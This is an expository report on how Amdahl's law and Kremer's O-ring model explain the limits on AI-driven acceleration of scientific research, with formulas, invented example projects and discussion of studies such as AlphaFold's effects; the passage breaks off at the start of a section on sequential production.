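# Amdahl's law and the O-ring model as accounts of research production

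## Research as a chain of stages

Amdahl's law and the O-ring model both describe how the output of a process depends on its parts. The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that a faster component shortens only the part of a program's running time spent using it. The economist Michael Kremer published the O-ring model in 1993 and named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, a product's value depends on every step of its production going right. Economists and AI researchers now apply both ideas to scientific research, mainly to work out how much artificial intelligence can increase the rate of discovery.

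The two models fit research because a research project also has steps, which include choosing a question, designing a study, running it, analysing the data, and writing up and checking the result. A new tool usually improves one or two of these steps and leaves the rest unchanged, so even a very large improvement in those steps may add very little to the project's output.

### Large gains in tools, small gains in results

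In drug development, the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) describes enormous improvements in research tools over much of that period. DNA sequencing became over a billion times faster after the 1970s, and the number of drug-like molecules that one chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold in the 1980s and 1990s. Such large gains at single steps can therefore coexist with falling output per dollar. Many other things changed in those sixty years, however, so this record alone cannot establish that the unimproved steps held the industry back.

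The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) observes in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that inverting the matrix behind one large regression would take a lifetime by hand but takes a computer a minute. Understanding of the economy has not advanced by anywhere near that factor.

AlphaFold 2 gives a cleaner test, because it arrived suddenly and does one well-defined job. The program, from the AI company Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. Determining one shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. AlphaFold nearly removed this step in July 2021, when researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted shapes almost overnight. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, compared proteins that had no known structure before AlphaFold with proteins that already had one,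 for which the predictions added little. Basic research, the next stage, rose by only 15 to 40% on the newly covered proteins relative to the others. Early drug research, a later stage, showed no detectable relative rise in three years, as measured by published tests of whether small molecules bind to a protein. That last estimate is noisy, drug firms keep many such tests private, and the drug work may yet come.

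Output here has to mean finished results of some worth, because counts of intermediate products can grow much faster. Mathematics has sped up with AI, and paper submissions doubled in some areas in less than twelve months, but METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a note from an organisation that evaluates AI models, could not put a firm figure on the value of the extra work. Software security shows a similar gap. Reports of flaws accelerated in 2026, though generally less in the more severe categories, and the lists of flaws that attackers have exploited grew much more slowly than the lists of known flaws.

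A gain at one step may do little for a research project as a whole, either because the other steps still take time or because they were done badly. Suppose a drug project used to take ten years, one of which was spent finding a protein's structure. If AlphaFold provides the structure immediately, the project still takes nine years. If the protein turns out to have nothing to do with the disease, the project fails, however quickly the structure arrived and however accurate it was. The two models differ on whether the time or the quality of the other steps limits research more, and the answer determines which improvements are worth funding.

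### Stage, speedup and quality

A *stage* is a step that a person or machine must carry out for a research project to yield a result. The boundaries between stages are partly a matter of choice. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, divide biomedical research into nine stages, from reading the literature to getting through peer review. Only one, running the experiment, is physical work. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, model four stages: finding a question, finding an idea, designing something to test, and testing it. What these stages involve depends on the field. In drug discovery, the question may be the lack of any molecule that binds to a malfunctioning protein, and the design is a particular candidate molecule. In mathematics, the question is an unproved conjecture,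 the design is the structure of a proof, and the test is checking that the proof is correct.

The chain is a simplification. Both groups note that real projects return to earlier stages. For example, a reviewer's objection can send a team back to the design of the experiment. The simplest way to keep the chain is to count all the time a team spends on a stage, including repeat visits, as that stage's time.

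*Speedup* is the old time divided by the new time, for one stage or for the whole project. In an example from Hebenstreit and colleagues, AI cuts an analysis of cell measurements from between 10 and 20 minutes to 5. The speedup of that task is between 2 and 4, but the speedup of the project may be hardly more than 1. Speedup differs from throughput, which is the number of experiments finished in a given time. One automated chemistry system ran 688 experiments in eight days, handling 16 samples in parallel. A person would need about half a day for each experiment, so the system's throughput was roughly 40 times that of one person, mostly because it ran samples side by side around the clock. A project that needs one long experiment gains far less from such a machine than one that needs hundreds of short ones.

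*Stage quality*, written q, is the expected fraction of full value that survives a stage. In the simplest case, a stage is either right or wrong and q is the probability that it is right, so an experiment with q = 0.7 is sound seven times in ten. Stage quality cannot exceed 1, whereas a speedup has no upper limit.

Two stages are *substitutes* to the extent that more of one makes up for less of the other. They are *complements* if a gain at one is worth more when the other is also good or fast, a property this report calls complementarity. It can be hard to predict which relation will hold. AlphaFold's predictions complemented experiments on protein structure, though one might have expected them to replace experiments. Hill and Stein found the rate of experimental structure determination almost unchanged. Structural biologists had started to use the predictions as templates, or first drafts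 against which to fit their own measurements, especially for proteins that resembled nothing already solved. Innovation Growth Lab (2025) reports a stronger effect, with researchers who build on AlphaFold 2 submitting new experimental structures at a rate 45 to 49% higher. The two findings are consistent only if the tool's users are a small part of the field, if they would have submitted more anyway, or if others submitted less. The second explanation has some support, since Hill and Stein cite work showing that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt the tool.

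### Four ways of averaging

A single formula covers everything from perfect substitutes to a strict bottleneck. The generalised mean of n inputs x₁ to xₙ, with weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1, is

M = (w₁x₁^θ + w₂x₂^θ + … + wₙxₙ^θ)^(1/θ)

The exponent θ is the *bottleneck parameter*. The formula gives the ordinary arithmetic mean when θ is 1 and the harmonic mean when θ is −1. It is undefined at θ = 0, but it approaches the geometric mean as θ approaches 0. As θ falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the smallest of the inputs.

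Jones shows what θ does with two equally weighted inputs that both start at 1. Every kind of mean then equals 1. Let one input, x, grow while the other stays at 1:

| x | Arithmetic (θ = 1) | Geometric (θ = 0) | Harmonic (θ = −1) | Minimum (θ = −∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.16 | 1.82 | 1 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 10 | 1.98 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 5,000.5 | 100 | 1.9998 | 1 |
| without limit | without limit | without limit | 2 | 1 |

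The harmonic mean of 1 and x never exceeds 2 because it averages reciprocals. As x grows, its reciprocal shrinks to 0 while the other stays at 1, so their average falls to one half, and the reciprocal of that is 2. If the inputs are speeds, the reciprocals are times. Two stages that took an hour each now take one hour in total, because one of them takes almost no time. This is a simple case of Amdahl's law. For any θ below 0, the ceiling in this example is 2 raised to the power −1/θ, which is 4 at θ = −½ and about 1.4 at θ = −2. A fairly modest change in θ therefore makes a large difference to how much an unlimited gain at one stage can raise the mean.

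The inputs are complements whenever θ is below 1. With the geometric mean, raising one input from 1 to 4 adds 1 to the result when the other input is 1, and adds 2 when the other input is 4. With the arithmetic mean, it adds 1.5 in both cases.

The means also differ when an input collapses. If one of the two inputs falls to 0, the arithmetic mean is still one half, while the other three are 0. Under the geometric mean, an excellent stage can raise the whole without limit, but a worthless stage reduces it to 0. Kremer's model falls under the geometric mean, since a product of stage qualities is their geometric mean raised to the power of the number of stages. But quality in his model cannot rise above 1, so the unlimited column of the table does not apply to it. Perfecting a stage that goes right half the time only doubles the project's chance of success.

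Jones points out that the tests used to compare AI models normally report the share of questions answered correctly, which is an arithmetic mean. That is reasonable for an exam, but it is a poor guide to how well a model would design a rocket, where one wrong answer can make the whole design fail.

### An invented project

The models are compared using one example throughout, a project with five stages. Each stage takes a share of the project's elapsed time and has a quality. The numbers are invented, and round enough to work through by hand.

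| Stage | Share of time | Stage quality (q) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | 10% | 0.5 |
| Design | 10% | 0.8 |
| Experiment | 50% | 0.7 |
| Analysis | 20% | 0.9 |
| Write-up and checking | 10% | 0.9 |

The total time is the sum of the stage times, and the chance of a sound result is the product of the stage qualities: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.227. About 23 projects in 100 end in a sound result, although no stage goes wrong more than half the time. Multiplying is valid only if each q is the chance that a stage goes right given that the earlier stages did, so that 0.7, for instance, is the chance of a sound experiment on a good question with a good design.

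The experiment is the longest stage of this project, taking half the time. The weakest is the choice of question, which takes a tenth of the time and is where most projects go wrong. Someone who wants to finish sooner will therefore look at a different row of the table from someone who wants to fail less often. Both are trying to raise the *yield rate*, the number of successful results per unit of time.

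Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight senior biomedical researchers about projects they had led from conception to publication in prominent journals. The projects lasted 72 months on average, and 73% of that time was cognitive work, compared with 50% in the invented project if everything except the experiment counts as cognitive. The researchers named running the experiment, getting published and analysing data as the longest stages. The invented project therefore spends a larger share of its time on the experiment than theirs did, and it leaves out the wait for a journal. The survey is weak evidence because it rests on eight people's recollections, and it provides no evidence about quality because every project succeeded.

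### Four views of the limit

There are four views of what limits research. The first is that time is the limit. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) supposes that 90% of scientific labour is routine and 10% is insight that has to come in sequence, so Amdahl's law caps the overall speedup at about 10. The second is that quality is the limit. Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, revive Kremer's rule that the qualities of tasks multiply, and add that a worker who hands one task to a machine can spend the freed time on the others. Scannell and Bosley also emphasise quality. In their model of drug discovery, a change of 0.1 in the correlation between a laboratory test and the outcome in patients can offset a tenfold or even hundredfold gain in the brute-force efficiency of testing. The third view, from Jones, is that the strength of the bottlenecks should be measured field by field, although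 the estimates he cites put θ below 0. The fourth is that retries and selection can compensate for a weak stage. In the model of Agrawal and colleagues, a team keeps drawing candidate designs until one passes its test. A design method that succeeds one time in twenty therefore needs twenty tests on average, and cheap enough tests make up for a poor method. This depends on *checking*, or finding out whether a stage or a finished result is right. Where checking is slow or unreliable, a team can retry many times without knowing which attempt to keep.

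## The view that time is the limit: Amdahl's law

In the 1960s, computer designers disagreed about whether large gains in speed would come from better single processors or from many processors working together. Gene Amdahl (1967) argued for single processors. He observed that about 40% of executed instructions were data-management "housekeeping", a fraction that had hardly changed in ten years. Each step of this work seemed to depend on the one before, so extra processors could not share it. A machine built for a single purpose might halve the fraction, but Amdahl thought it very unlikely that anyone could cut it to a third of its size. Extra processors could therefore make a program at most five to seven times faster. Amdahl concluded that designers would waste their effort on parallel processing unless they also improved sequential processing by nearly as much.

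The printed paper contains no equations, and accounts differ on who wrote the formula. Végh (2017), in *How Amdahl's law restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers*, credits Amdahl's successors. Amdahl (2007), in *Computer Architecture and Amdahl's Law*, recalled that he made a formula for the 1967 talk but did not publish it or call it a law. According to HPCwire's *Gene Amdahl a Personal Tribute* (2015), Willis Ware printed it three years after the talk in a RAND Corporation report, under the name "Amdahl's law". Amdahl meant it as an upper limit for one kind of computer, in which a single control unit directs many arithmetic units. Végh notes that the reasoning holds for any activity that people or machines can partly do in parallel, including activities unrelated to computers.

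### The formula and its ceiling

Set the old duration of a project at 1. Let p be the share of that time that belongs to the stages a new tool accelerates, and let s be the speedup of those stages. They now take p/s. The other stages still take 1 − p, which is the *serial share*. The new duration is the sum of the two, so the speedup of the whole project is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows without limit, p/s shrinks to 0 and S approaches 1/(1 − p). This ceiling depends only on the serial share.

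| Share of time accelerated (p) | s = 2 | s = 10 | s = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 4.81 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.90 | 6.90 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 9.17 | 50.3 | 100 |

If a tool makes half of a project ten times faster, replacing it with an infinitely fast tool increases the overall speedup by only 10%. Extending the original tool from 50% to 80% of the project nearly doubles the overall speedup. Small differences in the share of time that isn't accelerated matter most when that share is already small. The maximum speedup is 20 times when 95% of the time can be accelerated, and 100 times when 99% can. Anyone who forecasts that AI will make research 100 times faster has to show that it will accelerate more than 99% of the elapsed time.

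Most tools accelerate some stages more than others. If stage i took a share wᵢ of the old time and now has a speedup of sᵢ, it takes wᵢ/sᵢ, and the formula becomes

S = 1 / (w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + … + wₙ/sₙ)

This is the harmonic mean of the stage speedups, weighted by each stage's original share of the time, so Amdahl's law is the generalised mean with θ = −1.

In the hypothetical project, the experiment takes half of the time and the other four stages take the rest. If AI makes those four stages ten times faster but doesn't speed up the experiment, the new duration is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.50 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.55, and the speedup is 1/0.55 = 1.82. Even if the four stages took no time, the speedup would be only 2. The average of the stage speedups, weighted by their original shares of the time, is 5.5, which greatly overstates the speedup of the whole project.

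The experiment now takes 91% of the project's time, so speeding it up is more valuable. Doubling its speed in the original project would give a speedup of 1.33. After the other four stages have become ten times faster, the same improvement cuts the duration from 0.55 to 0.30, a further speedup of 1.83. The stages are therefore complements, even though they differ only in how long they take.

### The case for applying it to research

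*Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* (Blekhman, 2026) makes the strongest case for the law in biomedicine. AI can search the literature, propose hypotheses and analyse data, but these tasks do not set the pace of most research programmes. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award. Recruiting participants for a clinical study takes years, and breeding mice with the right genes takes many months. Ethics approvals and agreements between universities to share data or materials add many more months. When AI speeds up the tasks it can do, "the bottleneck just moves downstream". If reading and hypothesis generation take 5% of a project's timeline, making them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%.

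Blekhman's best example is a company that wants AI to accelerate drug discovery. Capable, a San Francisco startup, announced a laboratory that could go from a drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Of the six modules in its platform, only drug design used AI in the sense Blekhman discusses. The time savings came from an in-house animal facility, pre-approved protocols, and veterinarians on standby.

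The conclusion depends on the 5%, however, which is a supposition. Biomedical researchers surveyed by Hebenstreit and colleagues put 73% of their project time in cognitive stages. By Amdahl's law, the speedup would be 3.7 if AI removed all of that time, compared with 1.05 if it removed Blekhman's 5%. These ceilings differ by a factor of 3.5, largely because the two estimates count different things. Blekhman's covers only reading and hypothesis generation, while the survey's also covers analysis, writing, ethics approval and publication, some of which consists of waiting for other people.

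Hebenstreit and colleagues also considered a hypothetical 36-month project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 of physical work. Three of the physical months are biological waiting time, such as the growth of cells or tumours, which no machine can shorten. They assumed that very advanced AI would make cognitive work 100 times faster and the remaining physical work 25 times faster. The project then takes 3.6 months, a speedup of 10. If the three fixed months could also be made 25 times faster, the speedup would be 50. Those months were 8% of the original project and are 83% of the accelerated one. Most of the surveyed researchers thought the assumed speedups for designing and running experiments were too high.

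The serial share should differ between fields. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that AI could address perhaps 90% of what holds back pure mathematics, which would limit the speedup to 10 times, and perhaps 30% of what holds back commercial aviation, which would limit it to 1.4 times. Aviation needs "moving atoms, building infrastructure, changing institutions", which AI can help with but not radically accelerate. Both shares are illustrative, and Duraisamy concedes that they could shift once AI passes some threshold. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) is more optimistic about computational research, where literature surveys, rebuilding earlier methods for comparison, and data processing take the most calendar time and AI agents handle all three well. But the productivity studies it cites come from programming and customer service, so they do not show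 how much faster a whole research project becomes.

### The novelty bottleneck

*The Novelty Bottleneck* puts the limit in human judgement instead of laboratory work. The model treats a task as a series of E decisions. A fraction ν of them are novel, meaning that the AI agent cannot predict what the person wants, so the person has to specify them. The person also has to check the agent's output, correct its errors and divide the task into pieces. The model assumes that each of these costs grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so total human effort is

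H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where the three constants stand for checking, correcting and dividing. A better agent lowers the constants, but a task twice as large still needs twice the human effort. In a simulation with 30% novel decisions, human effort per decision was 0.84, where 1 is the cost of specifying one decision. A much more capable agent reduced it to 0.36. The simulation only puts numbers on the assumptions, and the paper does not present it as evidence for them.

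The human share of new work plays the role of Amdahl's serial share. The paper's ceiling of 10 for science rests on each insight depending on the results of the one before. A team therefore can't generate insights in parallel, but one fast thinker could still generate them in sequence. The paper accepts that an AI system thinking 100 times faster than a person could compress a year of such work into a few days. In that case insight becomes another stage that AI speeds up, and the ceiling of 10 no longer applies.

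The paper lists other ways its assumptions could fail. Tests and formal proofs can remove nearly all the work of checking, although someone still has to decide what to prove. If an agent learned during a task, the share of novel decisions could fall as the task went on. The paper describes this as the most likely way for its conclusion to be wrong.

### Work that does not stay fixed

Amdahl's law assumes that unaccelerated stages take as long as they did before, but in practice speeding up an early stage can slow a later one. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that reviews AI drafts. Some errors in the drafts escape review and return later as extra work. In their formula, the average wait depends on both the average length of tasks and how much that length varies.

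Suppose that tasks reach a reviewer at random, one every two hours on average, and that each takes exactly an hour by hand. On average, a task waits half an hour and is finished 1.5 hours after it arrives. If AI drafts each task, reviewing the draft takes 0.3 hours, but one draft in twenty contains an error that later takes the reviewer eight hours to repair. The reviewer's average work per task falls from 1 hour to 0.7, but the average time from arrival to completion rises to about 2.1 hours because other tasks queue behind the occasional long repair. At heavier loads, AI drafting can shorten the average time to completion. If 0.9 tasks arrive every hour, it falls from 5.5 hours to 5.0, because a reviewer working by hand would be busy 90% of the time.

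Coordination can also add work that did not exist before. Holtman and Gunther (2008), in *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability*, give the speedup from N processors as

N / (1 + a(N − 1) + bN(N − 1))

where a is the serial share and b is the cost for each pair of processors of keeping their data consistent. With b = 0 this is Amdahl's law. If a is 0.05 and b is 0.01, ten processors give a speedup of 4.3, but thirty give only 2.7. Amdahl's law alone would give 6.9 and 12.2. They compare this effect to Brooks's law, the rule that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

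Other changes remove work from the unaccelerated stages. If better designs halved the number of experiments in the invented project, experiments would take 0.25 of the original project time instead of 0.50. With the other stages ten times faster, the project's speedup would be 3.33, above the ceiling of 2, even though no experiment runs faster. The formula still works if the halving counts as a twofold speedup of the experiment stage, but then nobody can know the ceiling in advance.

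Shi's *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* (1996) describes the same loophole in computing. The law requires the old and new methods to take the same total number of steps. A simple sorting method makes roughly n² comparisons to sort n items, so a list of 1,000 needs about 1,000,000. Ten processors working in parallel, each sorting 100 items, make 10,000 comparisons each, and merging the ten lists takes at most 9,000 more. The speedup is about 53 with only ten processors because splitting the list removes most of the work.

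*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that fields will speed up at different rates, depending on how well they can remove the validation bottleneck. Software that checks formal proofs has already greatly reduced the work of validating results in mathematics, and AI that matches patients to clinical trials may shorten recruitment. The serial share measured before a new tool arrives is therefore a poor guide to the share that remains after researchers reorganise their work around the tool.

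### Overlapping stages

The formula also assumes that one stage ends before the next begins. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026), a paper on chip design, starts from the standard formula, in which a 20-fold speedup in one part of the work gives only a 1.235-fold speedup overall. But real workflows are not purely serial, so their duration depends on the *critical path*, the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before.

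The five stages of the invented project take 100 weeks in total, but if the team does the 20 weeks of analysis while the 50-week experiment is running, the project takes 80 weeks. Making the analysis instant would then save no time, because the team would still be waiting for the experiment. Making all four non-experimental stages ten times faster would reduce the project to 53 weeks, a speedup of 1.51, compared with 1.82 when the stages run one after another.

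The formula overstates the gain from speeding up the experiment. The experiment takes 50 of the 80 weeks, so with p = 62.5% and s = 10 the formula gives a speedup of 2.29. But the experiment would then take 5 weeks and the analysis 20, so the analysis would join the critical path. The project would take 50 weeks, a speedup of only 1.6.

Overlapping stages can save time even when no stage gets faster. Doing the analysis during the experiment shortened the project from 100 weeks to 80. Overlap also weakens part of Blekhman's case, because a laboratory that applies for its next grant while working on its current one does not lose the full 12 to 18 months, although a new laboratory with no other money might.

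### Elapsed time, labour and cost

The weights in the formula have to be shares of elapsed time. Végh calls it a common misconception to use shares of a program's instructions instead. Amdahl's own 40% was a share of executed instructions, which is a reasonable stand-in for time if most instructions take about equally long. In research, a task's share of labour hours can differ greatly from its share of elapsed time.

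Peer review shows how large the error can be. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a study in which it took 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on a review in each round. Suppose one researcher works on a project for 35 weeks of 40 hours, and three reviewers then spend six hours each during 17 weeks of review. Review accounts for 18 of 1,418 hours of labour, or 1.3%, but 17 of 52 weeks, or 33%. If AI did all the researcher's work instantly, the formula would give a speedup of 79 using labour shares, but the project would shrink from 52 weeks to 17, a speedup of 3.1. If AI wrote the reviews instantly, it would save 18 hours of labour, but it would shorten the 17 weeks only if journals also stopped waiting for people to agree to review, find the time and reply.

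Amdahl's law applies to shares of elapsed time, but the easiest data to collect are about labour. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) reports a survey of 31 doctoral students in computer systems research, who put 21.5% of their effort into designing algorithms and 20.1% into evaluating them. If those were shares of elapsed time, speeding up both stages could make research at most 1.7 times as fast. But a student may start a long evaluation and work on something else until it finishes, so evaluation can take a much larger share of elapsed time than of effort.

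The ceiling of 10 in *The Novelty Bottleneck* has the same weakness, because it starts from shares of scientific labour. Another part of the paper models a team on a large task and chooses the team size that finishes soonest, allowing for coordination overhead. Without AI, the fastest team has 100 people and takes 100 units of time. With agents that multiply each person's output by ten, the fastest team has about 18 people and takes about 55 units. Total labour falls tenfold, but the project finishes only 1.8 times sooner. The parameters are invented, but the example shows that a large saving in labour need not produce a similar saving in time.

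Shares of cost can mislead in the same way. A piece of equipment may account for half of a project's budget but only one weekend of its time. Halving its price would free money for other work and might allow more projects, but it would hardly shorten that project.

### Gustafson's reply

In 1988 researchers at Sandia National Laboratories reported speedups of between 1,016 and 1,021 on a computer with 1,024 processors. The serial share in their three programs was 0.4 to 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula would allow speedups of only about 110 to 200. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, attributed the difference to the law's assumption that the size of the problem is fixed. In practice, people who get a faster computer usually run a larger problem, such as a simulation with a finer grid, in about the same time. The parallel work grows with the machine, while loading the program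 and other serial tasks take about as long as before.

Let g be the share of the *new* time spent on serial work. The old machine would have needed g for the serial work and s times as long for the rest, so the speedup is

S = g + (1 − g) × s

This formula has no ceiling as s increases, but Shi showed that it is Amdahl's law in another form. The two formulas define the serial share differently. In Shi's example, ten processors spend 6 seconds on serial work and 4 seconds on parallel work. One processor would need 6 + 10 × 4 = 46 seconds, so the speedup is 4.6. Serial work takes 60% of the time on ten processors but 13% of the time on one, and putting 13% into Amdahl's formula also gives 4.6. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) makes the same point by letting the accelerated share grow with the size of the machine.

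The equivalent for research is to keep a project's length fixed and do more within it. Many projects already work this way, because a grant or a doctorate lasts a set number of years. Suppose the team in the invented project still takes 100 weeks after AI has made four stages ten times faster. It spends 50 weeks on the experiment, as before, and 50 on the other four stages, doing work that would once have taken 500 weeks. The whole project would have taken 550 weeks without AI, so the speedup is 5.5.

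Whether this is worth anything close to 5.5 times as much depends on whether the extra work makes the result more valuable or more likely to be right, which a count of hours or completed tasks doesn't measure. The team could compare ten times as many designs before choosing one, or analyse its data in many more ways, but it would still have run only one experiment. Each added processor lets a physicist use a finer grid and get a more accurate answer, but the tenth reanalysis of the same data may add nothing.

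There is little sign so far that individual papers have become larger. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) examines a large set of preprints and finds no apparent increase in the number of figures, tables or theorems in each. *AI won't fix a broken system* (Requarth, 2026) describes a study of 41 million papers in which scientists who adopted AI tools published three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics under study shrank by nearly 5%. More productive scientists may have been more likely to adopt the tools, so the comparison does not establish how much of the difference the tools caused. If they did cause much of it, researchers are using the time they save to start more projects of a similar size, and each project still has to go through the stages that AI has not accelerated.

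## The view that quality is the limit: O-ring production

Amdahl's law has no term for whether a result is right. A project that passes through every stage ten times faster counts as a tenfold speedup even if its answer is wrong. Kremer's O-ring model describes only how much of a product's value remains when many people can each spoil it, and leaves out how long each task takes.

### Kremer's production function

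*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer 1993) starts with the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because the temperature at launch made one of them, the O-rings, malfunction. A single weakness can also do damage on a smaller scale. Garments with slight flaws sell at half price, and a company with excellent design, manufacturing and accounting can still fail because of bad marketing.

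Production in the model consists of n tasks, with one worker for each. A worker's skill, q, is the stage quality of that worker's task, and very different workers can have the same q. Kremer gives three readings of q = 0.95:

- a worker who does the task perfectly 95% of the time and makes the product worthless the other 5%
- a worker who always leaves the product with 95% of its value
- a worker who does the task perfectly half the time and otherwise cuts the product's value to 90%

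The model treats all three alike because its firms care only about the average. People who use research have reason to care about the difference, because slightly imprecise papers are all still useful, while even five worthless papers in a hundred cause trouble for readers who cannot tell which five they are.

Expected output is

E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

B is the output per worker, with one unit of capital, when everyone does their task perfectly. Capital, such as equipment, is k, and its exponent α is between 0 and 1, so each extra unit of capital adds less output than the one before. With k and B both equal to 1, ten perfect workers produce 10 units, while ten workers with q = 0.9 produce 10 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 3.5.

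The O-ring model differs from ordinary economic models of labour mainly in assuming that quantity cannot replace quality within a single chain of production. Two mediocre chefs cannot do the work of one good one. A firm can copy the whole chain as often as it likes, but opening a second mediocre restaurant doesn't improve the meals in the first. Likewise, a laboratory can start more projects, but it cannot fix a badly designed one by adding a second poor designer.

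Agrawal and colleagues describe a dispute in materials science that depends on this assumption. A team from Meta and Georgia Tech built a model from 40 million quantum-chemistry simulations and used it to identify porous materials that might capture carbon dioxide from the air. Critics found problems with how well the candidates would bind the gas, and one wished the team "had computed a bit less and thought a bit more". A team member replied that the aim was to try more sophisticated techniques, not to settle on new materials. If the critics are right, a huge amount of computation did not make up for a weakness elsewhere in the design.

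Kremer also assumes that workers make mistakes independently. In research, mistakes may cluster, for example when one careless group carries out every stage. Suppose two stages each go right 80% of the time. If their failures are independent, both go right 64% of the time, but if the failures always fall on the same projects, both go right 80% of the time. When failures cluster, multiplying the two averages makes the field look less reliable than it is. The invented project's stage qualities already allow for this.

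### What follows from multiplying

Raising any one q by 1% raises output by 1%, whatever the quality of the other stages, but the absolute gain depends on them. Suppose a tool raises the quality of design from 0.8 to 0.9. The chance of a sound result rises by 6.6 percentage points if the team's other four stages each have a quality of 0.9, but by only 0.6 points if they each have a quality of 0.5. Because the stages are complements, the same tool is worth about ten times as much to the better team.

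Since q cannot exceed 1, improving a stage can multiply output by at most 1/q. The table applies this limit to the invented project. Its last column shows the effect of halving the gap between a stage's q and 1, for instance by raising q from 0.5 to 0.75.

| Stage | Quality now | Gain from perfecting it | Gain from halving the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
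| Design | 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| Experiment | 0.7 | 1.43 | 1.21 |
| Analysis | 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.06 |
| Write-up and checking | 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.06 |
| All five | 0.227 | 4.41 | 2.28 |

The weakest stage has the most room for improvement, but improving the other stages also helps. Perfecting the experiment multiplies the number of sound results by 1.43 even if the team still picks bad questions half the time. If only the worst stage counted, as in a strict bottleneck, a better experiment would not increase the number of sound results.

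Small gains at many stages compound. If ten stages each improve from 0.90 to 0.95, the chance that all ten go right rises from 35% to 60%, a factor of 1.72, although each stage improved by less than 6%. Kremer wanted to explain why output per person was twenty times higher in the United States than in Bangladesh when differences in skill seemed too small to account for it. If workers in one country completed each task correctly with probability 0.95 and workers in the other with probability 0.90, a product with about 55 tasks would be enough to produce that gap, without counting any difference in equipment.

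These results depend on how one counts tasks. Kremer notes that a waiter can be treated as having one task with q = 0.97 or three tasks (taking the order, serving the food and collecting the payment) with q of about 0.99 each, which gives the same product. Dividing a research project into fifty steps instead of five therefore doesn't make it less likely to succeed if each smaller step has a correspondingly higher q. Forecasts that apply a fixed error rate per step to more and more steps are justified only if the extra steps are new work.

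Kremer considers other versions, in which output is the product of the q's raised to a power smaller than 1/n. Skilled workers still gain from having skilled colleagues, but small differences in skill no longer produce large differences in output. At the power 1/n, the formula is the geometric mean, and improving q from 0.90 to 0.95 at ten stages raises output by only 5.6%. Kremer leaves the choice between versions to evidence and expects it to differ by industry. For research, the choice depends on what q measures. If each q is the chance that an essential stage goes right, the chance of a sound result must be the product of the q's, not raised to any power. If the q's are grades for how good each part of a paper is, that definition doesn't determine the power.

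Weak stages also discourage investment in strong ones. If workers in two tasks, such as machine maintenance and accounting, become half as good, output falls by 75%. The reward for greater skill in every other task falls by the same proportion, so workers there will invest less in training. Researchers in a field with unreliable materials and poor statistics would have less reason to learn careful experimental design, because even carefully designed experiments would often give unsound results.

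### Why similar people work together

Suppose two products each need two workers, and of the four workers available, two have q = 0.9 and two have q = 0.5. If the strong workers form one team and the weak workers the other, expected output is 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06 products. Two mixed teams would make 0.45 each, or 0.90 in total. A good worker adds most to a firm whose other workers are already good, so that firm outbids the others, and competition sorts people into teams of similar skill.

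The best teams also use more capital, because they are less likely to waste expensive equipment on a spoiled product. If α is one third and firms adjust their equipment to their workers, the 1.72-fold gain from better work at ten stages becomes 2.25-fold. By the same reasoning, scarce telescope time or sequencing capacity yields most when the most reliable groups use it, and giving it to them would widen the gap between them and everyone else.

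Kremer lists ten facts that fit the model. For example, secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at local banks, and rich countries specialise in complicated products such as aircraft. He grants that each fact may have several causes and argues only that together they make the model plausible. He does not measure anyone's q. He notes that academics often work with colleagues of similar skill, but adds that this may be because good researchers are better at teaching and learning from one another. This sorting is therefore not enough to show that research multiplies qualities, and data on what research teams produce are a better test.

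The conclusion reverses when one worker can back up another, as a co-pilot can. If a task succeeds when at least one of two people gets it right, two mixed pairs complete 0.95 + 0.95 = 1.90 tasks on average, while a strong pair and a weak pair complete 0.99 + 0.75 = 1.74. In research, an analyst and an experimenter depend on each other, so they gain from being equally good, but a second analyst who independently repeats the first one's work is a backup and adds most when the first is weak.

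In Kremer's model, firms with better workers also choose products with more tasks, because each added task raises the value of a perfect product but brings another chance of failure. If a research team adds a stage with q = 0.9, such as repeating its result in a second species, that stage must raise the value of a sound result by more than 11% to come out ahead, before counting its cost. With q = 0.5, the stage would have to more than double the value. If AI raises stage quality, the model predicts longer and more complicated projects as well as more successful ones.

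### Sequential production

So far the order of the tasks has made no difference, but it matters when workers can detect a mistake and stop before wasting more work on a spoiled product. In Kremer's example of Rembrandt's studio, one assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands if their work was acceptable.

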